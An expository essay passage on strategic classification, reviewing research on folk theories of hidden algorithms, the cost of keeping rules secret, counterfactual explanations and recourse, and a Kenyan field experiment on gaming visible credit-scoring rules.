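Researchers call people's informal explanations of how a technical system behaves "folk theories". *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) summarises this research, building on earlier work by Motahhare Eslami, Michael DeVito and others. TikTok users, for example, often assume that a video's reach depends on engagement, posting time and the number of hashtags. People act on these theories and revise them as they gain experience. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of social media apps, mainly the Chinese services Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Many deliberately clicked on posts or skipped past them quickly because they expected the algorithm to treat this as a sign of what they wanted.

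A recommendation algorithm is a learned evaluator for creators, because its ranking affects how many people see their work. Creators compare experiences and refine their strategies together, a practice Sophie Bishop named "algorithmic gossip". Pooling experiences should help them work out the rule, since a group can compare two similar posts that differ in one feature, while a single creator may never produce such a pair. The German project OpenSCHUFA pooled data systematically, collecting it from the public to try to reconstruct a secret credit score. Gossip is less systematic, and people may report their successes more readily than their failures. One person's guess can also reach a newcomer through ten people and look like ten confirmations.

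A claim about Upwork shows how a shared guess can go wrong. Freelancers there bid for jobs with tokens called Connects. Creativepool reports a coach's observation that people who buy Connects and bid frequently seem to get more interviews, and suggests that the platform may favour those who pay. But people who bid more often should get more interviews even if payment doesn't affect the ranking. Because buying and bidding increased together, the observation can't separate their effects. The same article mentions a highly rated freelancer who paid for extra visibility and still had his worst twelve months.

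There is little evidence that folk theories are correct. Studies of them mostly record what people believe, and researchers cannot check those beliefs against the actual rules because companies keep the rules secret. Professional investigators cannot see the rules either. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* describes an audit of Fiverr and TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The audit found that TaskRabbit's algorithm consistently ranked white and African American women lower in search results. One of the researchers, Christo Wilson, suspected that biased customer reviews fed into the ranking, but said they could "never say for sure how the algorithms work". People can therefore be right about a pattern in the verdicts and still be wrong about its cause.

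Only someone who knows the rule can properly check a folk theory about it. Researchers know the rule in the Alien Zoo, a game whose control groups get results without explanations, and in a lending experiment in Kenya that hid the rule from some participants. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) cites the lending experiment as evidence that people sometimes put effort into changing a feature in the wrong direction.

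### What hiding the rule costs the institution

People's mistakes about a rule can also cause mistakes for the institution that uses it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that trains a classifier f on the assumption that people will adapt to it perfectly, and then keeps f secret. People see examples of other applicants with f's verdicts, and use them to form an estimate f̂. They then make the cheapest change that f̂ would accept. The "price of opacity" is

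err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err is the share of people whom the firm misclassifies. The first term is the error when f judges people who are responding to f̂, and the second is the error when they respond to f itself. If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

Even a very good estimate of the rule can lead to many wrong verdicts. In the earlier example, the designer set the threshold at about 9.41 so that only writers who start above 8 would find it worth reaching. When the rule is public, everyone who starts between 8 and 9.41 moves up to the threshold and gets in. If they all believe the threshold is 9.36, those who start below 9.36 stop there, those who start between 9.36 and 9.41 don't move, and the filter rejects all of them. An error of 0.05 in the estimate produces wrong verdicts across a range 1.41 wide, because people who adapt gather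 at scores where the believed and actual rules disagree, which are those between 9.36 and 9.41.

Overestimating the threshold does much less damage than underestimating it. If everyone believes the threshold is 9.46, most go slightly further than they need to and still get in, and only those who start between 8 and 8.05 wrongly give up. A writer who suspects her estimate is imprecise can therefore aim a little higher than she thinks necessary, though this takes some extra effort.

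Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the firm's error rate if it changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as a public rule would misclassify. Suppose the public rule gets 5% of people wrong and secrecy changes the verdict for 15%. At most 5 of those 15 percentage points can be corrections of earlier mistakes, so at least 10 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 5 points. Below this limit, secrecy can reduce the error rate, for instance if it mainly leads to the rejection of unqualified people whom the public rule would have accepted.

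In a simulation with a single feature, hiding the rule raised the classifier's error by about 50 percentage points when each person saw only a few examples. The increase levelled off near 30 points at around 100 examples, although people's estimates of the rule were by then almost perfect. Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. There, the increase was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096. They also simulated applicants who learned only from their contacts on the site. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her features unnecessarily and lost the loan. Learning from contacts may therefore help well-connected people more than others.

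No real borrower adapted in these experiments, and the correct answers came from Prosper's own risk scores, not from repayments. The theory also assumes that adaptation never changes true quality, that people make the easiest change they think will get them accepted, and that the firm does not know what they believe. The second assumption is doubtful. If people stopped exactly at the boundary, scores would cluster there, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point to credit scores from 2003 that showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for cheaper loans. This evidence is imperfect because lenders also used other information and other cut-offs. Still, if few people end up close to the boundary, a small error in their estimates affects fewer verdicts, and the price of opacity should be lower than in the simulations.

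*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* studies an institution that judges people one after another while still learning its rule. People respond to a weighted average of its past classifiers, in which each step further back multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the institution's mistakes is roughly k/(1 − γ) times what it would be with a public rule, where k is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can alter to look like the same profile. If γ is 0.9 and k is 5, the factor is about 50. The paper proves that the factors 1/(1 − γ) and k, here 10 and 5, are each unavoidable in some situations, but it does not prove this for their product.

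These figures describe the worst case, in which an adversary chooses who arrives and how people decide between options that look equally good. The proofs also assume that the institution picks its classifiers without randomness and that some rule would classify everybody correctly once people adapted to it. An institution that already had such a rule and never changed it would make no mistakes in this model, even if it kept the rule secret. The risk comes from changing a hidden rule while people are still responding to its earlier versions, as a platform does whenever it retrains its evaluator without notice.

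Secrecy would do less harm if the institution knew what people believed about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if a firm can predict people's estimates of its rule, it can account for them in training and, with enough data, get close to the best result available to it. A platform that wants to keep its rule secret therefore has a practical reason to study its users' folk theories, including the false ones.

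## Do explanations of single decisions help people learn the rule?

A site could spare the writer at (5, 5) much of this trial and error by explaining its decisions. When it rejects her comment, it could name a small change that would have made the comment acceptable. Many researchers expect such counterfactual explanations to suit people, because people often imagine how things could have gone differently, especially after a bad result.

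Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, give the usual formal definition, which comes from Wachter and colleagues. Let x₀ be the original input, h the model and y′ the output the person wants. The counterfactual explanation is the input x′ that minimises

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x₀).

The term ℓ penalizes missing the desired output, θ measures how far x′ is from the original input, and C weights that distance. If the penalty is large enough to rule out missing the desired output, x′ is the nearest input the model would accept.

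The writer's comment scores 7 against a threshold of 8, with weights of 0.8 for courtesy and 0.6 for vocabulary. If θ is the squared distance, the nearest acceptable comment is (5.8, 5.6), the same point as the least-effort move in the standard theory. If θ instead adds up the sizes of the changes, (5.8, 5.6) is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 away, while raising courtesy alone takes a change of 1.25, so the nearest acceptable comment is (6.25, 5).

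Each explanation gives her one example of a comment that would have passed. She can learn more if she knows that the rule is a weighted sum and knows how the site measures distance. She can then work out the ratio of the weights from the first explanation, which uses squared distance, because the changes of 0.8 and 0.6 are proportional to the weights. The second shows her only that courtesy has the larger weight.

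The site could also list the features that mattered most, which for this rejection would be courtesy first and vocabulary second. The list would not show how much each feature needs to change, so the commenter would still have to guess. But the same list holds for every comment this filter judges, whereas the counterfactual explanation applies only to her comment.

### Feeding aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tests whether counterfactual explanations help people learn, using an online game about a subject on which nobody has prior beliefs. Players look after a herd of aliens for 12 rounds. Each round, they feed the herd zero to six leaves from each of five plants, which makes 16,807 possible feeds. A model trained on artificial data then grows or shrinks the herd by up to ten aliens. After every second round, all players see a summary of their last two choices.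 Some also see a counterfactual explanation for each choice, which is a similar feed that would have worked better.

In the harder version, the herd does better with more of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the feed also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The easier version drops the condition on plant 5. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each version and analysed data from 39 and 43 of them after checks on attention and effort.

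Players without explanations barely learned the harder version. Everyone began with 20 aliens, and by the last round every player without explanations was down to the minimum of two. Players with explanations improved and were significantly ahead from round 9. In the easier version, some players learned without explanations, but those who received them were ahead from round 5.

The design of the game helps explain this failure. Only about 12% of possible feeds meet both conditions of the harder version, compared with 29% for the single condition of the easier one. Because the herd could not fall below two, a player who had reached that minimum saw the same result from a slightly bad feed as from a terrible one. The writer has the same problem with bare rejections, which don't show how close she came. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations help when verdicts contain little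 information, but weaker evidence about evaluators that return detailed scores.

The second comparison was between two kinds of counterfactual explanation. The nearest input that a model would accept can be unrealistic, so some methods permit only plausible ones. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, plausible counterfactuals were feeds that appeared in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people, again for 12 rounds, and analysed data from 74, of whom 40 saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 saw plausible ones. Players who saw the closest ones had significantly larger herds in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to work better.

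One likely reason is that a plausible feed usually differed more from the player's own choice, which made it harder to see which change mattered. Players new to an alien world also had no sense of what was plausible there. The result may not carry over to credit, because loan applicants have a sense of what is realistic for them.

The third comparison was between upward explanations, which describe a choice that would have worked better, and downward ones, which describe a choice that would have worked worse. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, recruited 161 people for 12 rounds of the easier version and analysed 158. Of these, 39 received upward explanations, 38 downward ones, 41 a mixture, and 40 none. Players given upward explanations did better than those given none from round 4 onward, those given downward ones from round 7, and those given the mixture from round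 8. Players given the mixture did better than those given none over the last five rounds. Downward explanations had no detectable benefit.

The players' own questionnaire ratings of how clear and usable the feedback was did not reflect this. The averages were 0.76 for upward explanations, 0.75 for the mixture, 0.71 for downward ones and 0.76 for no explanation, and the differences were not significant. In the first study, players who received explanations had rated their feedback as more helpful and more usable than players who received none. The later study combined many questions into one score, which may have hidden such a difference. Even so, a company that surveyed its users could easily conclude that its explanations were working when they were not.

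### A rule or a recipe?

A player can grow a large herd without understanding the rule. The same feed always has the same effect in this game, and players choose a feed from scratch in each round, so someone could copy one good suggestion, repeat it until the end and do very well. A commenter can't do this, because her next comment will be about something else.

Kuhl and colleagues therefore asked players after the game which plants had mattered and which had not. Each question had a maximum score of five, and random answers would average 2.5. In the harder version, players with explanations averaged 3.0 for the relevant plants and 3.2 for the irrelevant ones, compared with 1.9 and 2.4 for players without explanations. In the easier version, the two groups' scores were almost the same, although their herds differed. These scores are a crude measure, however. Every player with explanations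 identified plant 2, which drives the growth, compared with 57% of those without.

The comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals shows more clearly that a group can perform better without being better at naming the relevant plants. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger herds, but they averaged 2.9 for the relevant plants, which was not significantly better than chance. Players who saw plausible ones averaged 3.2, which was significantly better than chance. The two averages did not differ significantly, so the comparison does not show that plausible counterfactuals teach more.

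In the study of direction, players with upward explanations answered more of these questions correctly than players with downward ones (6.6 versus 5.2 out of 10). Players with no explanation averaged 6.7, but Kuhl and colleagues excluded "I do not know" answers, which many of these players gave. The remaining players had probably worked something out.

These results suggest that players learned some feeds that worked and part of the rule. Kuhl and colleagues doubt that people can build an accurate picture of a whole system from a few explanations of single decisions. They contrast their findings with a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which counterfactual-style explanations did not help people manipulate an abstract system, and suggest that the alien game was more engaging. Another difference is that Lim and colleagues tested people in a separate phase after the explanations had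 ended, when people no longer had a recipe to copy.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in which 236 people estimated house prices. Each person was given either no explanation, importance scores for each feature, ordinary counterfactual explanations, or "interval" counterfactual explanations, which give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. At first, participants saw a house's features, an AI's price and any explanation they had been assigned. Those with interval explanations estimated the true price more accurately than those with none, while the other two kinds did not significantly improve accuracy.

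Röber and colleagues then removed the AI's price and the explanations, and asked participants to predict both the true price and the AI's price. No group did significantly better than another. The explanations had helped people use a prediction they could see, but there was no sign that people had learned how the model worked. In the final part, participants who could see all of a house's features let the AI decide significantly more often if they had received interval explanations than if they had received none, even though they had not been significantly better at predicting its prices. Relying on the AI was often sensible, because it was usually more accurate than they were.

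These participants were judging houses and had no score of their own to raise, so they may have had less reason to study the model than a rejected applicant would. Explanations can also work better if they are designed to help people transfer what they learn, as *Transferable XAI* (2026) found when it tested explanations that relate one prediction task to another. People who received them remembered the important factors better than people who received ordinary explanations of a single task, and their decisions followed the explained model more closely.

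### Advice on getting a better decision

A rejected loan applicant may not care about the rule as long as she gets the loan. Researchers call advice on how to get a better decision "algorithmic recourse". It often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, such as "the loan would be approved if annual income increased by $10k", but recourse and explanation have different purposes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that a purely explanatory counterfactual may change a person's race or gender, whereas recourse has to consist of things the person can do. Even a change the person could make can be unreasonable. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling a loan applicant with a high school diploma to get a master's degree.

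The institution also doesn't know everything that makes a change easy or hard for a particular person. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested how people cope with this. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had rejected for internships. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, which was not an input to the model. They earned a bonus only if the model then accepted the student, and the bonus was larger if the courses took less time.

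In the first experiment, with 100 people, some rejections came with a counterfactual, the nearest résumé that the model would have accepted, and others with a ranked list of the three most important skills. The model accepted similar shares of students, 78.5% with the counterfactual and 77.2% with the list. When the timetable suited the counterfactual's advice, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.08 with the list. When following the advice took three semesters but a two-semester plan existed, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list.

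Most participants followed the counterfactual closely and so missed a faster plan. The model's weights were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from the most important skill to the least. Suppose the counterfactual asks for two more stars in the top skill and one in the second, which adds 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 points. If the top skill has only one course in the first two semesters, a student could instead take that course, two in the second skill and one in the third, which also adds 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.1 points. Someone with the ranked list might try this plan, but someone with only the counterfactual has little reason to think it would work.

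In another experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues showed 102 people two counterfactuals instead of one. The model accepted 88.1% of the students, compared with 72.3% for the list. However, when both suggestions took three semesters, successful plans averaged 2.95 semesters, compared with 2.36 for the list. About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the counterfactuals, mostly because they were specific. The researchers deliberately made the advice slow, so the results don't show how often this happens in real life, but they do show that people will follow specific suggestions even when faster plans are available, and still prefer that kind of advice.

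### A better score without a better outcome

Recourse can also fail in a way the applicant may never notice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. The nearest input that the model would accept might be the same visitor without a cough. The hospital's own explanation would then lead him to game the model, since taking cough drops would change the prediction and get him in but leave him just as infectious.

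The problem arises because a counterfactual explanation depends only on the model. The search for the nearest acceptable input treats a symptom of the outcome in the same way as a cause. König and colleagues propose to search instead for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 is the good outcome itself, x describes the person, do(a) means that the person really carries out the action, and γ is the level of confidence that the person wants. Cough drops fail this test, but vaccination could pass it.

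Such advice can demand more effort. If only courtesy makes a comment better, the advice to the writer at (5, 5) would be to raise courtesy alone. All of her effort would then improve the comment, but getting the same verdict would take 56% more effort than moving to (5.8, 5.6), so she may prefer the advice to make that move.

Improvement lasts, which gives a borrower one selfish reason to choose it over gaming the model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an institution retrains its model after people have followed its advice. If a lender's advice leads borrowers to open dummy credit card accounts, the number of accounts stops predicting repayment. The retrained model then gives it less weight, and the advice no longer works. König and colleagues add that a lender that promises to honour such advice commits itself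 to misclassifying people, but without that promise, the changes people made may not count under its next model.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In their experiments with credit data, models that accounted for causes gave people less incentive to change features that don't affect the outcome. However, the borrowers' responses were simulated, and both approaches require knowledge of what causes what. A lender rarely knows this in full, and a comment site would first have to decide what makes a comment good.

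Advice that would be bad to follow can still help someone challenge a decision. König and colleagues argue that an explanation for this purpose should be faithful to the model, including its mistakes. Suppose the site tells the man that it would have posted his adoption comment without the words "I am gay". This is insulting as advice, but it gives him the evidence he needs that the filter made an error, and he doesn't have to experiment to get it.

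### Explanations that cannot mislead

Misreading an explanation can also leave people worse off, even if they care only about their score. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) examine which explanations prevent this. They call a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing, after weighing the gain in score against the effort or money the change took.

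A common way to explain a complex model is to show a simpler approximation of it. Suppose an insurer predicts a customer's cost as g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, where x is something she can change and a lower prediction is better for her. At x = 1, the prediction is 1 and the slope is 2. If the insurer explains the model with a straight line of that slope, she will think that lowering x by one unit reduces the prediction by 2. If changing x by d costs her d², she expects a net gain of 2d − d² from lowering x by d. This is largest at d = 1, so she moves to x = 0, expecting to gain 2 at a cost of 1. But g(0) is also 1, so she pays 1 without lowering her prediction.

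Vo and colleagues prove that an approximation f can be safe for people with every possible cost only if

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every x that would really improve the prediction. In other words, it must never exaggerate the gain from a change that helps. The straight line fails this test. At x = 0.5 it implies a gain of 1, while the true gain is about 0.19. In a simulation with this formula and 100 customers, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single case, misled 95% of them into a loss. A curved approximation misled 49%.

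A recommendation avoids the problem if it states both the change and the exact prediction that would follow. For example, the insurer could tell the customer that moving to x = 0.8 would lower her prediction to about 0.77. She can see that she would gain 0.23 at a cost of 0.04, and she would decline if the cost exceeded the gain. Counterfactual explanations do this when they include the resulting score. Vo and colleagues also prove that an institution loses nothing by using only such recommendations, since they can produce any non-harmful response that another kind of explanation could. This result requires that people with the same features who receive the same explanation respond in the same way.

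The guarantee holds only if the customer knows her own costs, the insurer keeps its model unchanged until she reapplies, and she chooses only between following the recommendation and doing nothing. The last assumption matters for Upadhyay and colleagues' participants. A three-semester plan that ends in an internship may well be better than no plan, so following it could count as non-harmful even though a two-semester plan was available.

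An institution can also choose, from among harmless recommendations, the ones that serve its own interests. In a simulation with German credit data, Vo and colleagues trained the model and its recommendations together. The model's F₁ score, a measure of accuracy, rose to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for standard counterfactual explanations. In a related simulation, the learned recommendations guided people towards inputs for which the model predicts well, which are not necessarily the inputs that are best for those people.

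Finally, in this theory a response is harmful only if it leaves the person who makes it worse off, after counting the change in score and the effort or expense of obtaining it. By this definition, a hospital visitor who takes cough drops to get in has not made a harmful response, even if he infects the patients he visits.

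## What changes when people can see the whole rule?

A site could go beyond explaining single decisions and publish the filter's features, weights and threshold. The writer at (5, 5) could then work out which acceptable comment takes the least effort to write, without first being rejected, as the standard theory assumes everybody does. Publishing the rule would also make gaming easier, so the site's decisions might get worse. How much worse depends on whether people respond to a visible rule as the theory predicts.

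### Paid to look like a high earner

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) provides the best evidence, from a field experiment in Nairobi. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The app imitated lenders who score borrowers from this kind of data. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them.

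One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from people's phone use that they earned a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent or good with technology. Everyone knew the target and the reward, but the researchers randomly hid or showed the rule. When the rule was shown, people saw how much each call or text was worth and could move sliders to find out what any combination would pay. Once people had seen the rule for a target, they never got a challenge for that target with the rule hidden.

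The standard rule for income came from weeks when people had no reason to change their behavior. It paid 0.625 cents for each call a person made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. When the rule was hidden, people made 4.7 fewer calls than in ordinary weeks, sent 12.5 more texts and received 17.4 more. At the rule's rates, these changes would have cost them about 7 cents. When people could see the rule, they made 13.7 more calls than in ordinary weeks, sent 17.5 fewer texts and received 6.5 fewer, which would have earned them about 15 cents more.

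None of these individual figures is reliable. The estimate of 13.7 extra calls, for example, has a standard error of 12.9, so the true average could easily be zero. The pattern across all the challenges is clearer. When the rule was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when people could see it.

People facing a hidden rule may have acted on mistaken beliefs, not just at random. About 21% of the estimated changes under hidden rules were statistically significant in the wrong direction, and 14% in the right direction. If people had ignored the challenge, only about 5% would have been significant in either direction by chance. This comparison is rough because the same people contribute to many of the estimates. But the pattern is consistent with Goergen and colleagues' finding that people who expected an AI to assess them changed their behaviour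 to suit criteria nobody had given them.

The experiment made the visible rules unusually easy to use. Each rule had at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) adds that people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app described a deduction as, for instance, one shilling for every ten texts. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), mentions that when participants joined, they also discussed ways of changing each kind of behaviour. A bank that published a model with hundreds of features and gave no such help would probably get a weaker response.

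### What publishing cost

The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person would have received if the app had known the truth about them. They then calculated the typical error, giving extra weight to large ones. They did this for the standard rule and for a "manipulation-robust" rule, which they had designed to expect gaming. The 2025 version of the paper reports these errors, pooled over eight targets:

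| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead would result in an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. That increase is 59% smaller, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 19 percentage points. The difference in error between the two rules is statistically significant when both are visible, but could be due to chance when both are hidden.

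The 2020 version pooled only three targets and reported somewhat larger errors. With the standard rule, the error was $4.00 when the rule was hidden and $4.93 when it was shown. With the robust rule, the errors were $3.80 and $4.31. The revision reaches the same conclusion.

The 23% loss may be higher than usual, because Björkegren and colleagues preferred targets for which the standard and robust rules differed. They acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to manipulation. On the other hand, each challenge lasted only a week, and people who live with a published rule for years could find easier ways to satisfy it.

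The income predictions had little accuracy to lose. Ten features of phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation in people's incomes, which makes the typical error just 1.3% smaller than it would be if everyone were paid the average amount. Showing people the standard income rule raised its error from $3.55 to $3.68, and the robust rule's advantage could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a visible rule than about how much accuracy a good credit score would lose.

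People can sometimes discover a rule that is kept hidden. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a swindler who studied a phone-based lender for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Most of the lender's honest customers presumably knew much less about the rule than he did.

### How a rule can expect gaming

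The robust rule puts less weight on features that are easy to change. To identify these features, the researchers first paid people for changing a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call they received, and measured how much that behaviour changed. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones.

In their model, a person who knows the rule shifts a feature by

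γβ/c,

where β is the feature's weight, c is how costly it is to change, and γ is the person's ability to game. Because each unit of the feature is worth β, the shift raises the person's payment by γβ²/c.

The estimated value of c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls. Under the standard income rule, someone with γ = 1 should therefore send 0.395/0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts and gain about 4.5 cents. The reward for calls should lead to only about one extra call, worth 0.8 cents.

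If everyone gained 4.5 cents, the gain would be easy to correct, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example. But one person gains 4.5 cents and another, with γ = 2, gains 8.9 cents, so their payments differ by about 4.5 cents for a reason unrelated to income.

The gain grows with the square of the weight, so a smaller weight reduces this distortion quickly. The robust rule deducts only 0.107 cents for each text sent. At that weight, the person with γ = 1 gains about 0.33 cents from sending fewer texts and the person with γ = 2 gains 0.65, a difference of about a third of a cent. The weight on calls falls much less, from 0.625 to 0.542. The robust rule also ignores incoming texts and uses evening texts instead, which are somewhat harder to change.

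With one feature, the designer chooses the constant α and the weight β that minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²,

where y is the payment that the person ought to receive and x is their ordinary behaviour. The standard method leaves out γβ/c and so assumes that people will carry on as before. This makes the standard rule slightly better as long as nobody adapts. In data from ordinary weeks, its pooled error was $3.66, compared with $3.74 for the robust rule.

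Dropping every feature that is easy to change discards useful information. Another common approach is to retrain the model whenever people adapt, but this failed badly in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 before people responded and about 4,200 afterwards. Retraining shifted weight to other features, and the error was about 1,500 once people responded to the new rule. The next round of retraining nearly restored the original rule, and the error returned to about 4,200. The robust rule's error was about 7 both before and after people responded.

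The researchers chose the numbers in that simulation to show how much harm manipulation can do. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule almost matched the robust rule after about four rounds, but then began to get worse. For the intelligence target, it eventually did worse than the initial rule.

Few institutions could pay hundreds of people to change their behaviour one feature at a time, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to predict how Kenyans would respond to different payments. Their predictions agreed only loosely with the experiment (a correlation of 0.30), but in a simulation of the income target, a rule based on them achieved about four fifths of the improvement of one based on the experiment's measurements. When the target was intelligence, a rule based on the predictions made almost no difference. Some respondents were good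 at spotting loopholes, including one who pointed out that a person paid by the second could call a friend and leave the line open all day.

The method also treats every response as gaming. That is reasonable here, because making more calls does not raise anyone's income. But a comment filter that gave less weight to anything people could easily change might give less weight to courtesy, if that were easy to improve, and writers would then have less reason to become more courteous. The 2020 version of the paper excludes such cases, giving the example of a student who "games" a test by studying for it.

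### Unequal ability to game

People differ a lot in how easily they can change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The 2020 version of their paper put the difference at 2.5 times. Suppose two people have the same income and phone habits, but one is at the 90th percentile and the other at the 10th. Under the same visible rule, the first can shift each feature twice as far and gain twice as much. If a loan depended on reaching a threshold, the lender might approve the first and refuse the second even though both were equally likely to repay.

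The lender couldn't easily correct for this. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier to change their behaviour, and much of the variation between people came from factors the researchers had not observed. The robust rule reduces the monetary advantage because it puts little weight on features that are easy to change, but someone with twice the ability still gains twice as much.

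The method is designed for accuracy, which can conflict with fairness. If high earners are better at gaming the rule, signs of gaming help identify them, so the method can give *more* weight to features that are easy to change. A lender looking for rich borrowers might welcome this, but a poor applicant could reasonably complain that the rule now rewards an advantage unrelated to how they handle money.

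The effort people put into gaming matters too. Björkegren and colleagues point out in the 2020 version that a firm may be content for everybody to waste effort on a test as long as the test predicts accurately, while a government concerned with people's welfare may not be. Their method lets the designer count this effort against a rule when choosing one.

Publishing the rule may still be fairer than keeping it secret, because it reduces differences in how much people know about the rule. The swindler with 30 SIM cards shows how large those differences can be under a secret rule. Publication does not reduce differences in how easily people can respond.

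### People misread weights they can see

People can see the whole rule and still misjudge how to respond to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked 100 people to advise a family member on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. Participants saw a bar chart of the features and their weights, and had ten hours to divide among the features. Some saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either balanced or unbalanced.

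Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and any further hour by 1 point. With two balanced features, the best plan was to give each four hours and divide the remaining two in any way. With two unbalanced features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. The résumé's weight was high enough that an hour raising it by 2.5 points added more to the total than an hour raising the cover letter by 5.

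| Features and weights | People who found the best answer |
|---|---|
| Two, balanced | 21 of 27 |
| Four, balanced | 14 of 25 |
| Two, unbalanced | 5 of 24 |
| Four, unbalanced | 1 of 24 |

The fall from 21 of 27 to 1 of 24 probably exaggerates how much harder it became to understand the rule. In both balanced cases, dividing the hours evenly was one of the best answers, so someone who ignored the weights could still find it. The unbalanced cases required a more exact answer. With two features, only one split into whole hours was best when they were unbalanced, compared with three when they were balanced.

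People tended to spend too little time on the most important feature. With two unbalanced features, they spent an average of 2.13 hours too few on the more important one, or about 5.9 hours instead of 8, which is closer to an even split than to the best answer. With four, they spent 4.11 hours too few on the interview, the most important feature. Eighteen of the 24 people put some time into the LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was wasted.

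Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones, and that they may also dislike leaving a feature untouched. Some participants seemed drawn to weak spots. When the weights were balanced, everyone who answered badly spent too much time on the résumé, which had started with a lower score. A participant could also have understood the weights perfectly and got the arithmetic wrong. The sliders in the Kenyan app did this arithmetic for people, so they may have been as useful as the weights.

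Misreading the weights can waste all of a person's effort. Suppose the writer at (5, 5) sees a filter with a weight of 0.8 on courtesy and 0.6 on clean vocabulary, but takes them to be 0.6 and 0.8. She still calculates her score as 7, one point below the threshold. She therefore raises courtesy by 0.6 and vocabulary by 0.8, which takes her to (5.6, 5.8). She expects a score of 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 5.8 = 8. The real score is

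0.8 × 5.6 + 0.6 × 5.8 = 7.96,

so the filter rejects the comment. She has made exactly as much effort as the correct response would have taken, but put 64% of it into vocabulary instead of 36%.

The same mistake affects other writers differently. One who starts at (6, 4) has a real score of 7.2 and needs 8, but she believes her score is only 6.8. She moves to (6.72, 4.96) and scores 8.35, which gets her accepted but takes more than twice the necessary effort. Another starts at (7, 4.5), where the filter would already accept her, and makes changes she does not need. A writer at (4, 7) believes her score is 8 and changes nothing, but her real score is 7.4 and the filter rejects her.

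### When misreading hurts the institution

An institution might expect to benefit from such mistakes, since people who misread its rule are worse at gaming it. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this depends on who makes them. In their model, responding to the rule never changes whether a person is qualified. Consider the people who would get in if they read the weights correctly, but don't get in because they misread them. Let Q be the number of them who are qualified and U the number who are not. If accepting a qualified person is worth u⁺ and accepting an unqualified one costs u⁻, then their mistakes hurt the institution when

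u⁺Q > u⁻U.

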